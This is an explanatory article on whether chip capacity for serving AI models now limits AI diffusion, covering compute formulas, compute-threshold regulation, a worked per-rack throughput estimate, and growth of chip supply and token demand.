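# Inference capacity as a limit on the spread of AI

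## Training, serving and the claim that serving is now the limit

Inference capacity is the amount of output that a stock of computer chips can produce when running finished AI models for users. Developers first use computing power, or compute, to create a model, which is called training. Each user request then takes more compute, which is called inference, or serving. For years, public debate about AI and compute was mostly about training. More recently, it has also come to include the claim that the world has too few chips to run existing capable models for everyone who wants them, and that this shortage now determines who can use AI at scale.

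### What each job takes

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During training, a computer feeds the model text, measures how badly the model predicted each next piece, and adjusts the parameters to make later predictions slightly better. During inference, the parameters don't change. The model takes in a request and produces a reply piece by piece, and each new piece depends on the text before it.

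Those pieces are called tokens, and each may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) wrote for Congress, gives the example of "unbelievable", which a model may split into "un", "believe" and "able". An English token averages about three quarters of a word. Both training and inference run on AI chips. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which performs many calculations at once. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is designed more narrowly for the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of a model's computation.

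*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that passing one token forward through a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training takes about 6N operations per token. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, and serving T tokens takes about 2NT. The two are equal when T = 3D, regardless of the model's size. Serving has therefore used more operations than training once the model has handled more than about three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on.

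*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) presented Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training took about 6 × 10^23 operations. Serving would exceed that total after 4.2 trillion tokens, or 4.2 billion exchanges of a thousand tokens each. This estimate is rough because it leaves out the experiments that precede a training run and the extra computation that long inputs require, which Kaplan and colleagues could neglect because their inputs were 1,024 tokens long. It also counts only operations, although a chip generating a reply often has to wait for data from memory.

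Developers can typically train a large model only once, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, and they spread that expense over all later use. Inference compute keeps growing with use, since twice as many requests of the same kind take about twice the compute. Developers therefore consider the compute needed for serving when they design models. Chinchilla used the same training compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but has a quarter of the parameters, so it needs roughly a quarter of the operations to serve each token, and it scored better. Many developers have since gone further. Training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a given training budget, but developers who expect heavy use often train a small model on far more than that, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). They deliberately use training compute less efficiently to get a model that takes less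 compute to run.

### Why policy counted training

Training drew regulators' attention first because researchers had found that training compute predicts how good a model will be. Kaplan and colleagues trained models across a wide range of sizes and found that the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls as a power law in training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. Halving the loss therefore takes about a million times as much compute, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, called "a pretty bad scaling relationship". But the relationship was dependable and held over many orders of magnitude. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models, corrected the earlier work by showing that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. It remained true that whoever could pay for more training compute could expect a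 more capable model.

Training compute also has practical advantages for a regulator. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can verify it without seeing a company's secrets, and a developer who cuts it to escape a rule generally ends up with a weaker model. A compute threshold also spares small firms, since they estimate that renting chips for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the measure is crude, because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They recommend thresholds only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

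The European Union and the United States both adopted such thresholds. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold was still in force in July 2026, according to the consolidated text in *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), though the European Commission can change it. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025 in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). His own order of June 2026 instead directs agencies to identify "covered frontier models" by testing models' cyber capabilities, according to *Controlling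 Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

Neither compute threshold depends on whether a model has a hundred users or a billion. The European count does include some inference, because a recital of the AI Act, quoted by Heim and Koessler, includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which involves running a model. It excludes what happens after release. The revoked American order came a little closer to covering serving capacity with a second threshold, for computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second "for training AI". A cluster of that size at full speed would reach the 10^26 threshold in about twelve days. Heim and Koessler note in a footnote that the same cluster could equally be used to deploy models.

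### Reasoning models and agents

Two developments made inference more important. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 improved with more training and also with more compute when answering. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. o1 solved 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a separate scoring function picked the best of 1,000 attempts. Going from 74% to 93% therefore took about a thousand times as much generated text from the same trained model.

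This weakens the link between training compute and capability on which the thresholds rest. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that, on certain benchmarks, an ordinary model of similar scale would need ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model. *The Inference Gap*, a paper on the governance of such models, describes the resulting loophole, in which a developer keeps the training run below the legal threshold and makes up the difference with inference. The size of the loophole depends on the use, because a developer who replaces training with inference pays for the extra compute on every answer. This works well for solving a few valuable or dangerous problems but poorly for serving millions of people. Heim and Koessler had already cited estimates that improvements after the main training run can be worth as much as a five- to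 twentyfold increase in training compute. They still advised regulators to count only the main run, and to take the improvements into account when testing what a model can do.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes running a model for outside users from running it inside the lab to help make a better one, for example by having it attempt thousands of problems and training it on the attempts that succeed. The chips do much the same work in both cases, but when accounting for compute, it makes sense to count the work inside the lab as training because it doesn't serve users.

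The second development was the agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and with little human involvement. A coding agent, for instance, reads a program's files, changes a few lines, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Each step is a new request to the model, and the input typically contains everything that has happened so far. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark from the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis, dates the turning point to November 2025 and the coding agent Claude Code, and says that this kind of work now dominates inference traffic.

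The benchmark draws on 393 recorded Claude Code sessions. When these were replayed on one large open model, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output, and a tenth of requests had more than 272,000 tokens of input. The firm's older standard test assumed 8,000 in and 1,000 out. The sessions came from the firm's own staff, who may not work the way people at an ordinary software company do. The input figure also overstates the new computation, because a well-run system reuses saved intermediate results from earlier steps for over 90% of the input. Even so, an agent that runs for hours and starts other agents is not limited, as a chatbot is, by how much its user can type and read, so the tokens each user consumes can grow very fast while the number of users hardly changes.

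### Three versions of the claim

People who say that inference is "now the bottleneck" can mean quite different things:

1. Weak: inference uses more compute than training.
2. Middle: at current prices, users want more inference than the available chips can supply.
3. Strong: this shortage limits the diffusion of AI more than a lack of skills, a lack of trust or the shortcomings of the models do.

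These versions are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. The weak version is about how companies divide their compute, and it could be true without a shortage anywhere. A company might assign nine tenths of its chips to serving customers and still have idle machines at night. Conversely, a company that keeps most of its chips for training may turn customers away as a result, in which case the middle version is true of that company but the weak one is not.

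The middle version of the claim depends on the words "at current prices". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, frames the question this way in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) and concludes that a crunch is probably near, if it has not already begun. Demand for tokens depends on their price. If tokens were free, demand would exceed any supply, and at a high enough price, demand would fit whatever chips exist. A shortage in the strict sense therefore shows up as rationing, by quotas, queues or refusals, and ends once providers raise prices far enough. Chips are still scarce after that, and the users who leave because of the higher price go without because of that scarcity, but they don't show up in queues.

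The strong version, that capacity limits diffusion more than anything else does, needs the most evidence. Diffusion is the spread of AI use across people, firms and countries, and USCC defines it in terms of large-scale adoption in existing systems and business operations. The strong version implies that extra chips, with the same models and users, would spread AI further than better staff training or more reliable models would. Epoch AI accepts something close to the middle version but doubts that a shortage must price out everyday users. It argues that models become cheaper to run so quickly that smaller ones could take over today's ordinary uses, while the largest go to work such as coding that can bear a high price per token. If that is right, a shortage would limit how intensively people use the best models but leave the number of people who use AI largely unchanged. Much of the disagreement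 over the strong version may arise because some people use "diffusion" to mean how intensively AI is used and others use it to mean how many people use it.

### How far a shortage is a choice

Most AI chips can both train and run models. USCC describes GPUs and TPUs this way, and this dual use complicates export controls, which restrict the chips themselves. A developer with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it between serving today's customers and building the next model. If customers are waiting, it could in principle pause a training run to serve them, but the next model would then be later or weaker. When such a company reports a shortage of inference capacity, the shortage therefore depends on how it has chosen to divide its chips, which takes some work to establish. It could also have trained a smaller model for longer, as many developers do, and served more people with the same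 chips.

A provider cannot always gain serving capacity by pausing training. Chips that worked well for training do not always suit serving the largest models with the long inputs that agents produce. Quilici and colleagues found that Nvidia's older Hopper generation struggled to serve Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, partly because of the model's size and partly because nobody had yet tuned the software for that pairing. Many providers also have no training to pause. A cloud company that only runs open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, already uses all its AI chips for serving. When those chips are at capacity, it can only raise its prices, turn customers away or buy more chips.

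## Calculating how many tokens the world's chips can serve

Judging whether there are enough chips requires an estimate of how many tokens they can produce. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, May 2026) calculates how many tokens per second one rack of chips could produce with one particular model, then multiplies by the number of racks sold. The calculation is simple enough to redo by hand for another model or chip, and redoing it shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

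The calculation used Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's own index, running on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips with links fast enough for all of them to run one model together. The basic request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Queries on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, averaged about 6,000 tokens in and 800 out, and the researchers rounded up to the sizes commonly used in speed tests.

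### Prefill and decode

A model answers a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes all the input tokens in parallel. For each token it computes keys and values, which are lists of numbers it will use when processing later tokens, and the chip keeps them in memory as the KV cache. In decode, the model writes its reply one token at a time, reading the cache for each new token and adding that token's keys and values to it. Without the cache, the model would have to process the whole text again for every token it wrote.

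Both stages take arithmetic, and both require the chip to move data between its memory and its processors. A chip can do the two at once, for example by loading one layer of the model while it computes the layer before. Epoch AI therefore takes the time for a stage to be whichever of the two is longer:

time = max(operations ÷ operations per second, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can move per second. The formula is a simplification, but one of the two times is often so much longer that adding the shorter one would hardly change the result.

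In prefill, the chip loads each parameter once and uses it on thousands of input tokens, so arithmetic takes most of the time. In decode, it loads the same parameters to produce a single token, so serving one user at a time would leave most of its arithmetic capacity idle. Providers therefore process many users' requests together, which is called batching. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* compares it to putting several passengers on one bus. The chip reads the parameters from memory once per step for the whole batch. Batching doesn't reduce the amount of KV cache the chip must read per user, because each user has a different text and so a different cache.

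### The formulas

The arithmetic again comes to about two operations per parameter for each token. Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. It has 1 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for any one token, and the active ones are what count here:

operations per token for the parameters = 2 × active parameters

Looking back at earlier text, known as attention, takes further operations:

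operations per token for attention = 2 × (key length + value length) × context length × heads × layers

Context length is the number of tokens the model compares each new token with. Heads are the separate comparisons each layer makes between a token and the earlier ones. Because the model compares every input token with the ones before it, total attention work in prefill grows with the square of the input length.

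The data to move consists of the parameters and the cache. The parameters of Kimi K2.6 take half a byte each in the format that the researchers assumed, or 500 gigabytes (GB) in all. With large batches, the chips have to load practically all of them at every step, because different users' tokens go to different experts. For the cache, the formula is:

cache bytes = numbers stored per token per layer × layers × bytes per number × context length × users

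This comes to about 280 megabytes for an 8,000-token input, or 35 kilobytes per token. The figure is low because Kimi K2.6 compresses the keys and values it stores. The compression roughly quadruples the arithmetic for attention during decode, but it is worthwhile because reading the cache is the main thing that slows decode down.

### One rack, worked through

A GB200 rack can perform 720 × 10^15 operations per second at 4-bit precision and move 576 terabytes (TB) per second. Let B be the number of users in the batch.

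In prefill, applying the parameters takes 64 billion operations for each of 8,000 tokens. At the rack's speed, this takes 0.7 milliseconds (ms) per user, and attention raises it to about 1 ms. Loading 500 GB takes 0.9 ms for the whole batch, and writing the cache adds a negligible 0.0005 ms per user. Prefill time is therefore determined by arithmetic and is about B ms for a batch of B users.

In decode, the rack has to load the parameters 1,000 times, once for each token of the reply. That takes 868 ms whether the rack serves one user or a thousand. Reading each user's cache 1,000 times adds about 0.5 ms per user. The arithmetic takes at most 0.5 ms per user, so data movement determines how long decode takes.

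The processors are thus mostly idle in decode, and the memory is mostly idle in prefill. A technique called chunked prefill uses both by cutting the next batch's input into pieces and processing them while the current batch is in decode. What matters then is the total arithmetic and the total data movement over a full cycle:

cycle time = max(1.5B ms, 869 ms + 0.5B ms)

The two are equal at B = 869. Dividing the tokens produced in a cycle by the cycle time gives the throughput:

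| Users in the batch | Cycle time | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 1.07 s | 374,000 | 935 |
| 869 | 1.30 s | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 s | 667,000 | 333 |

Adding users to the rack slows existing users only slightly until there are 869. Beyond that point, extra users only slow everyone down. At 869 users, chunked prefill cuts the cycle from about 2.2 seconds to 1.3. The gain is smaller in practice because the chips cannot combine attention work across requests as efficiently as they combine the rest of the work. Epoch AI accounts for this in its final figures.

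The study derives 0.3 ms per user for the arithmetic in decode but uses 0.5 ms in the sum. With 0.3 ms, throughput would level off near 1,090 users, at a level about 15% higher, which is a small difference compared with the other uncertainties.

### Speculative decoding

Decode is slow because the model must finish one token before it starts the next. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Each correct guess saves a full read of the parameters. Epoch AI estimates that good implementations triple decode throughput at a given batch size but multiply overall throughput by only 1.6 to 2, because speculative decoding does not speed up prefill.

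It helps only while data movement is the limit. In the worked example, it lets the rack approach its maximum of 667,000 tokens per second with fewer users, but it could not raise that maximum, because arithmetic sets it.

### Checking against real machines

These figures assume perfect hardware and software. Epoch AI corrected them using InferenceX, a public set of speed tests by SemiAnalysis. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, the tests run open-weight models on real chips with fixed lengths of input and output, and anyone can look up the settings and logs behind a result.

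The researchers used 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6, to find the corrections that best matched the measured delays. With these corrections, chips reached 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated bandwidth, and lost another 5 ms on each token to communication and scheduling. The low bandwidth figure probably includes time the chips spend sending data to one another, which the formulas leave out.

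With these corrections, the estimate for a GB200 rack falls from about 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. Nearly all of the fall comes from the 65% compute efficiency (65% of 640,000 is 416,000), because arithmetic speed limits a rack running a large batch.

The estimate's weak point is that most of the evidence comes from smaller and slower set-ups than the one it describes. The uncorrected model overestimated the measured runs fivefold on average. It did better on the faster runs, but even the fastest Kimi runs in the data were well below what the researchers expect of a full rack. Their estimate works out at about 5,600 tokens per second per chip. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* lists 255 for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip that isn't part of the 72-chip rack, with requests of the same length in June 2026. That test used DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has about 50% more active parameters,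 and required 75 tokens per second for each user, while Epoch AI required 35. It's not clear that these differences explain a twentyfold gap. The 400,000 figure seems closer to what a well-tuned rack could do than to what providers were getting from theirs.

### The world totals

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 racks of the faster GB300, or 3.4 million chips in all. Epoch AI applied the same corrections to both types of rack and repeated the calculation for longer inputs. The last column below adds back the input tokens.

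| Input and output per request | Output tokens per second | Input and output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

Spread over everyone on earth, the output comes to somewhere between 150,000 and 7 million tokens per person per month.

Output falls fortyfold from the top row to the bottom, mainly because each reply comes with sixteen times as much input. Input and output together fall less than threefold, and most of that decline comes from the quadratic growth of attention. Any comparison with published token counts therefore depends on whether those counts include input.

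### Agents reuse most of their input

The bottom row, which is meant to represent agents, is probably too low. The study treats each request as a single exchange with entirely new input, but an agent mostly repeats its earlier input, so a provider that has kept the KV cache from the previous step only needs to process the new part.

The study's own numbers give a rough estimate of what this is worth. Half a billion tokens per second from 48,000 racks means that each 1,000-token reply takes about 100 ms of a rack's time, most of it for prefill. If the cache already existed, the rack would still have to read it for each new token. At 128,000 tokens, the cache is 4.5 GB, and reading it 1,000 times takes about 26 ms at 30% of the stated bandwidth. The same racks might then produce about four times as many tokens, and more with speculative decoding.

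Reusing the cache also changes what limits the rack. When all the input is new, arithmetic becomes the limit at a smaller batch size for long requests. Epoch AI finds that the batch size at which throughput levels off falls from 869 to 130 when the input grows to 25,000 tokens. Elsewhere the study describes long coding requests as more limited by memory, which is hard to reconcile with that result unless the provider reuses the cache.

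SemiAnalysis built AgentX, the benchmark based on recorded Claude Code sessions, to measure this kind of work. It keeps a fixed number of sessions running at once, including the helper agents they start and the pauses between steps. The text is synthetic, but SemiAnalysis preserves the length of each request and how much of it repeats earlier text. Each replayed session begins with a unique marker so that the system can't score well by reusing one session's cache for another. AgentX tests whether the hardware can serve agents but doesn't measure whether the agents complete their tasks correctly. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* also makes this distinction.

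How much a provider can reuse depends on how much cache it can store. Quilici and colleagues compared two similar Nvidia chips serving DeepSeek V4 Pro. The B300 has 50% more fast memory than the B200, but had room for about twice as much cache (43 million tokens against 22 million) because the model's parameters take up the same space on both. With 384 sessions running, 91% of the input was already in the B300's fast memory. With only 196 sessions, the B200 had 73% in fast memory and fetched nearly 20% more from slower memory in the host computer.

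Requests also have to reach the chip that holds their cache. In one test of another model, MiniMax M3, on GB200 chips, the system reused only 29% of the input when it could have reused 96%, because sessions kept going to chips that held another session's cache.

Cheaper storage can help. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius, in which a server with eight B300 chips handled 512 coding sessions for eight hours. Using fast memory alone, the server spent 60% of its prefill work on text it had already processed. Adding a shared store of solid-state drives multiplied output per chip by 3.7 and raised the share of successful requests that got a first token within five seconds from 44% to 97%. WEKA sells this kind of storage and had a strong incentive to choose a workload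 that overflows fast memory, but the gain is close to the rough fourfold estimate above.

### Why peak speed misjudges a chip

Statistics on the world's compute often convert chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (an older, Hopper-generation chip) that would have the same peak speed. This can be badly wrong for agent work. Epoch AI responded in November 2026 with the Inference Performance Index. The index, presented in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as by peak speed. It estimates how much of a fixed set of work a chip can serve, expressed in GB300s. According to Nexithon Technologies, a GB300 has 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100 but about 25 times its capacity for agents.

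Memory explains much of the difference. Eight H100s with 80 GB each have 640 GB in total. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 GB, which leaves 17.5 GB per chip, enough for the caches of about four sessions of 128,000 tokens. A GB300 rack has 20.7 TB, and after one copy of the model is loaded, about 280 GB per chip is left, enough for about 62 sessions. Each chip in the rack therefore has about 16 times as much memory for caches, without counting any difference in bandwidth.

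A chip's capacity also depends on the size of its group. The index gives a GB300 in a 72-chip rack about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, although both use the same silicon. Each chip in the rack has to store and repeatedly read only a seventy-second of the model, compared with an eighth in the smaller group.

Other tests point in the same direction, but the size of the gain varies widely. NVIDIA reports that the GB300 rack delivers up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of the H200 (a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100) on the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times on the larger Kimi K3. These are a seller's best cases, but a bigger gain on the larger model makes sense, because a larger model leaves an older chip with less room for caches. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports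 a twentyfold lead on AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. Quilici and colleagues found that the 72-chip rack lost its advantage on the smaller MiniMax M3. Ordinary B200 and B300 servers produced more tokens per dollar, partly because the software that assigns requests to chips couldn't keep up in the larger system.

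So no single number can rank chips for inference in general. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) similarly argues that different kinds of agent need different proportions of arithmetic, bandwidth and memory. The index is a better guide than peak speed for the long coding sessions it models, and probably a worse one for short chatbot replies. The choice of measure already affects estimates of world supply. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reports that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year by the index, but only 2.6-fold in 8-bit operations.

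### Changing the model or the required speed

The number of active parameters determines most of the arithmetic, and the total number determines how much data the chips must load. In the worked example, doubling the active parameters would raise the arithmetic time per user from 1.5 ms to about 2.3 ms and cut the maximum throughput by a third. Doubling only the total parameters would not change the maximum, but the rack would need about 1,740 users to reach it.

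Kimi K2.6 is probably smaller than the best closed models. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Epoch AI guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Kimi sells close to cost. On that guess, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to serve. If that cost reflects time on the chips, the estimate of 20 billion tokens per second would fall to about 5 billion for a model like GPT-5.5. More capable models have also come out since Kimi K2.6, which scored 152 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

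The required speed matters because each user receives tokens more slowly when a batch is large. The study's minimum of 35 tokens per second is roughly what Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 delivered in spot checks. A rack that produces 400,000 tokens per second could serve about 11,400 people at that speed. It could serve half as many at twice the speed if its total throughput stayed the same, but throughput usually falls with smaller batches.

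Nexithon Technologies reports a test of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 that gives an idea of the range. With five requests at a time, the system produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each user, and nine in ten users got their first token within 0.2 seconds. With 1,536 requests at a time, it produced 48,929 tokens per second, but each user got only 32, and the time within which nine in ten users got their first token rose to more than nine seconds. Quilici and colleagues consider a wait of more than five to ten seconds to be at the edge of live service. Overnight jobs can tolerate such a wait, so the same rack has more capacity for them than for conversations.

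Nexithon Technologies therefore recommends measuring goodput, the number of requests per second that meet every target for delay. As load increases, goodput peaks and then falls, even while total throughput is still rising. Goodput also depends on whether a provider runs the two stages, prefill and decode, on the same chips or on separate ones. Using the same chips works better when users need a quick first token, while using separate chips works better when later tokens must come quickly. TaiChi, an experimental system that serves requests under both kinds of target, achieved up to 40% more goodput than the best versions of either arrangement.

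### What the total leaves out

The Blackwell racks made up only about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, measured by peak speed. If the other 60% served as many tokens per unit of peak speed, the top row of the table would rise from 20 billion to 50 billion tokens per second. How much the other 60% would add for agents depends heavily on which chips it includes. By the index's figures, an H100 provides only a tenth as much agent capacity per unit of peak speed as a GB300, so a large stock of Hopper chips would add little. Google's chips may add much more. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) found that Google's TPUv7 delivered 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as three leading Nvidia and AMD chips when serving the model GLM-5.2 in AgentX at 8-bit precision.

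Other omissions make the total too high. The calculation counts racks sold, but Epoch AI notes in its data on chip shipments that chips take time to go into operation and that some may never do so. It also treats every rack as fully loaded around the clock, although users' demand rises and falls over the day. Most importantly, it counts all chips as available for serving, but developers also need many of them for training and experiments.

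## Comparing the growth of supply and demand

According to Epoch AI, the Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025 could have served all the tokens the world was then using, at least for short and medium inputs. Supply and demand have both grown several-fold since then, so a forecast of shortage depends on which is growing faster. Analysts can estimate growth in supply fairly well from chip sales, but growth in demand is much harder to estimate because nobody can directly observe how many tokens people would use at today's prices if there were always enough chips.

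### How fast supply is growing

Epoch AI published several estimates during 2026:

| Published | What grew | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| May | Tokens the chips could serve, for a fixed model and request length | 3.4-fold |
| October | Compute of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold |
| November | Compute of all chips sold so far | 2.6-fold |
| November | Capacity of all chips sold so far to run agents | 4.6-fold |

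The May estimate combined 3.4-fold annual growth in compute with 4.1-fold annual growth in memory bandwidth. Serving capacity can grow with bandwidth for a while, but the slower trend eventually limits its growth. The researchers modelled short and long requests separately, found little difference, and used 3.4 for both.

The October estimate, from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, measures new chips each quarter, not the total in existence. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, and growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year from 2024. Bogaart and colleagues report signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

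If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock of chips will eventually grow at that rate too. The surge in 2023 temporarily raised the stock's growth, which has averaged about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 according to Epoch AI's sales data. The 2.6-fold growth reported in November suggests that the effect of the surge has mostly passed, so the May figure now looks too high for raw compute.

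It may still be too low for agents. An average unit of raw compute became almost 1.8 times as useful for running agents within a year (4.6 divided by 2.6), mainly because newer chips have more memory and faster links. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks could increase that usefulness further. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports Nvidia's own measurements, in which a Vera Rubin rack ran coding agents with up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB300 rack. Even if customers got only a tenth of that gain, agent capacity would keep growing faster than raw compute as the new racks came into use.

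Nvidia's accounts allow a rough check on Josh You's estimate of 2.5-fold growth. The company's data centre revenue rose 117% in a year, according to *'Now, compute is revenue'* (Kelly, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023, although the gains come in jumps when a new generation arrives. Nvidia's sales of compute therefore grew about 2.2-fold if performance per dollar did not change that year, and about 3.2-fold if it improved at the average rate. You's estimate is within that range.

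The largest developers have been growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. A company can sustain this only by taking a larger share of the world's chips each year. If its compute grows fourfold while the total grows 2.6-fold, its share rises by about half every year, which cannot continue for long once the share is large.

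### What holds supply back

An advanced AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside it, and packaging that joins the two on a thin slice of silicon. Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor manufacturing. So they can get more processors by outbidding phone makers for existing factory time, but they can get more HBM and packaging only if suppliers expand.

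Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI, and it has since eased. The Taiwanese company TSMC does most of this work. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a projection by the market researcher TrendForce that TSMC's shortfall would narrow from about 20% to 10% during 2026.

Memory has become the larger problem. Somala (2026), in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, found that the four designers' spending on HBM rose from about $12 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2025. Part of that rise may reflect higher prices rather than more memory. Manufacturers can make more HBM by making less ordinary memory, but one wafer of HBM takes the factory capacity of three wafers of standard server memory, according to Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain*.

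Buyers of phones and computers bear some of the cost. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity, as Android Authority reported in December 2026. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026 and shipments of phones and PCs to fall about 14%. AI companies can probably keep outbidding these buyers for some time, so memory slows growth in the supply of AI chips but does not set a fixed limit on it.

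Finished chips also need electricity. According to a November 2026 report by Asianet Newsable, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* lists grid connection delays and shortages of power equipment, packaging and memory as limits on data centres. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and developers will not build all of them. The growth rates above count chips when they are sold, so they do not reflect these delays. Where power is the limit, an operator can still add capacity by replacing old chips with ones that do more work per megawatt.

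Developers could also run out of money, since they are ordering infrastructure that costs far more than they earn. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined this risk for Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders have since provided or committed nearly all of the $50 billion.

Most of it, $34.5 billion, is for a separate company that buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the unprotected $4.5 billion, which they would also recover last in a default. Five data centre projects raised another $15.2 billion, and Google gave the lenders similar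 support.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. This is fairly persuasive because much of the lending came before Anthropic's revenue rose to more than $47 billion in May 2026. It is less useful for predicting what would happen after a bad year, because Broadcom and Google profit from the same boom, and a fall in demand for AI could weaken them just when lenders called on their guarantees.

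### Estimating demand from token counts

The most direct evidence on demand is the number of tokens that companies process. Google reported 1.2 billion tokens per second across all its products, which probably includes input. If it does, and each request has 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, Google generates about 130 million output tokens per second. The newsletter Exponential View estimated a world total of 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or about 5 billion per second. Epoch AI found that both counts were growing roughly tenfold a year. Google accounts for about a quarter of the world total, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

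Five billion tokens per second is about 3% of the 156 billion input and output tokens that the Blackwell racks could in theory process each second with 25,000-token inputs. Yet providers report being short of chips, which is odd given so large a surplus. Presumably they get much less throughput from their racks than the calculation assumes, run larger models, or use many of their chips for something other than serving.

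The growth rate is also hard to interpret. If served tokens grow tenfold a year while the chips' capacity to serve a fixed model grows 3.4-fold, the remaining factor of about three must come from something else. Providers could be using idle chips or moving chips from training to serving, but neither can continue for long. The other possibility is that the average token takes less computation than before, because more tokens come from smaller models or are input that the system has already processed. In that case, the tenfold figure overstates how fast the need for chips is growing.

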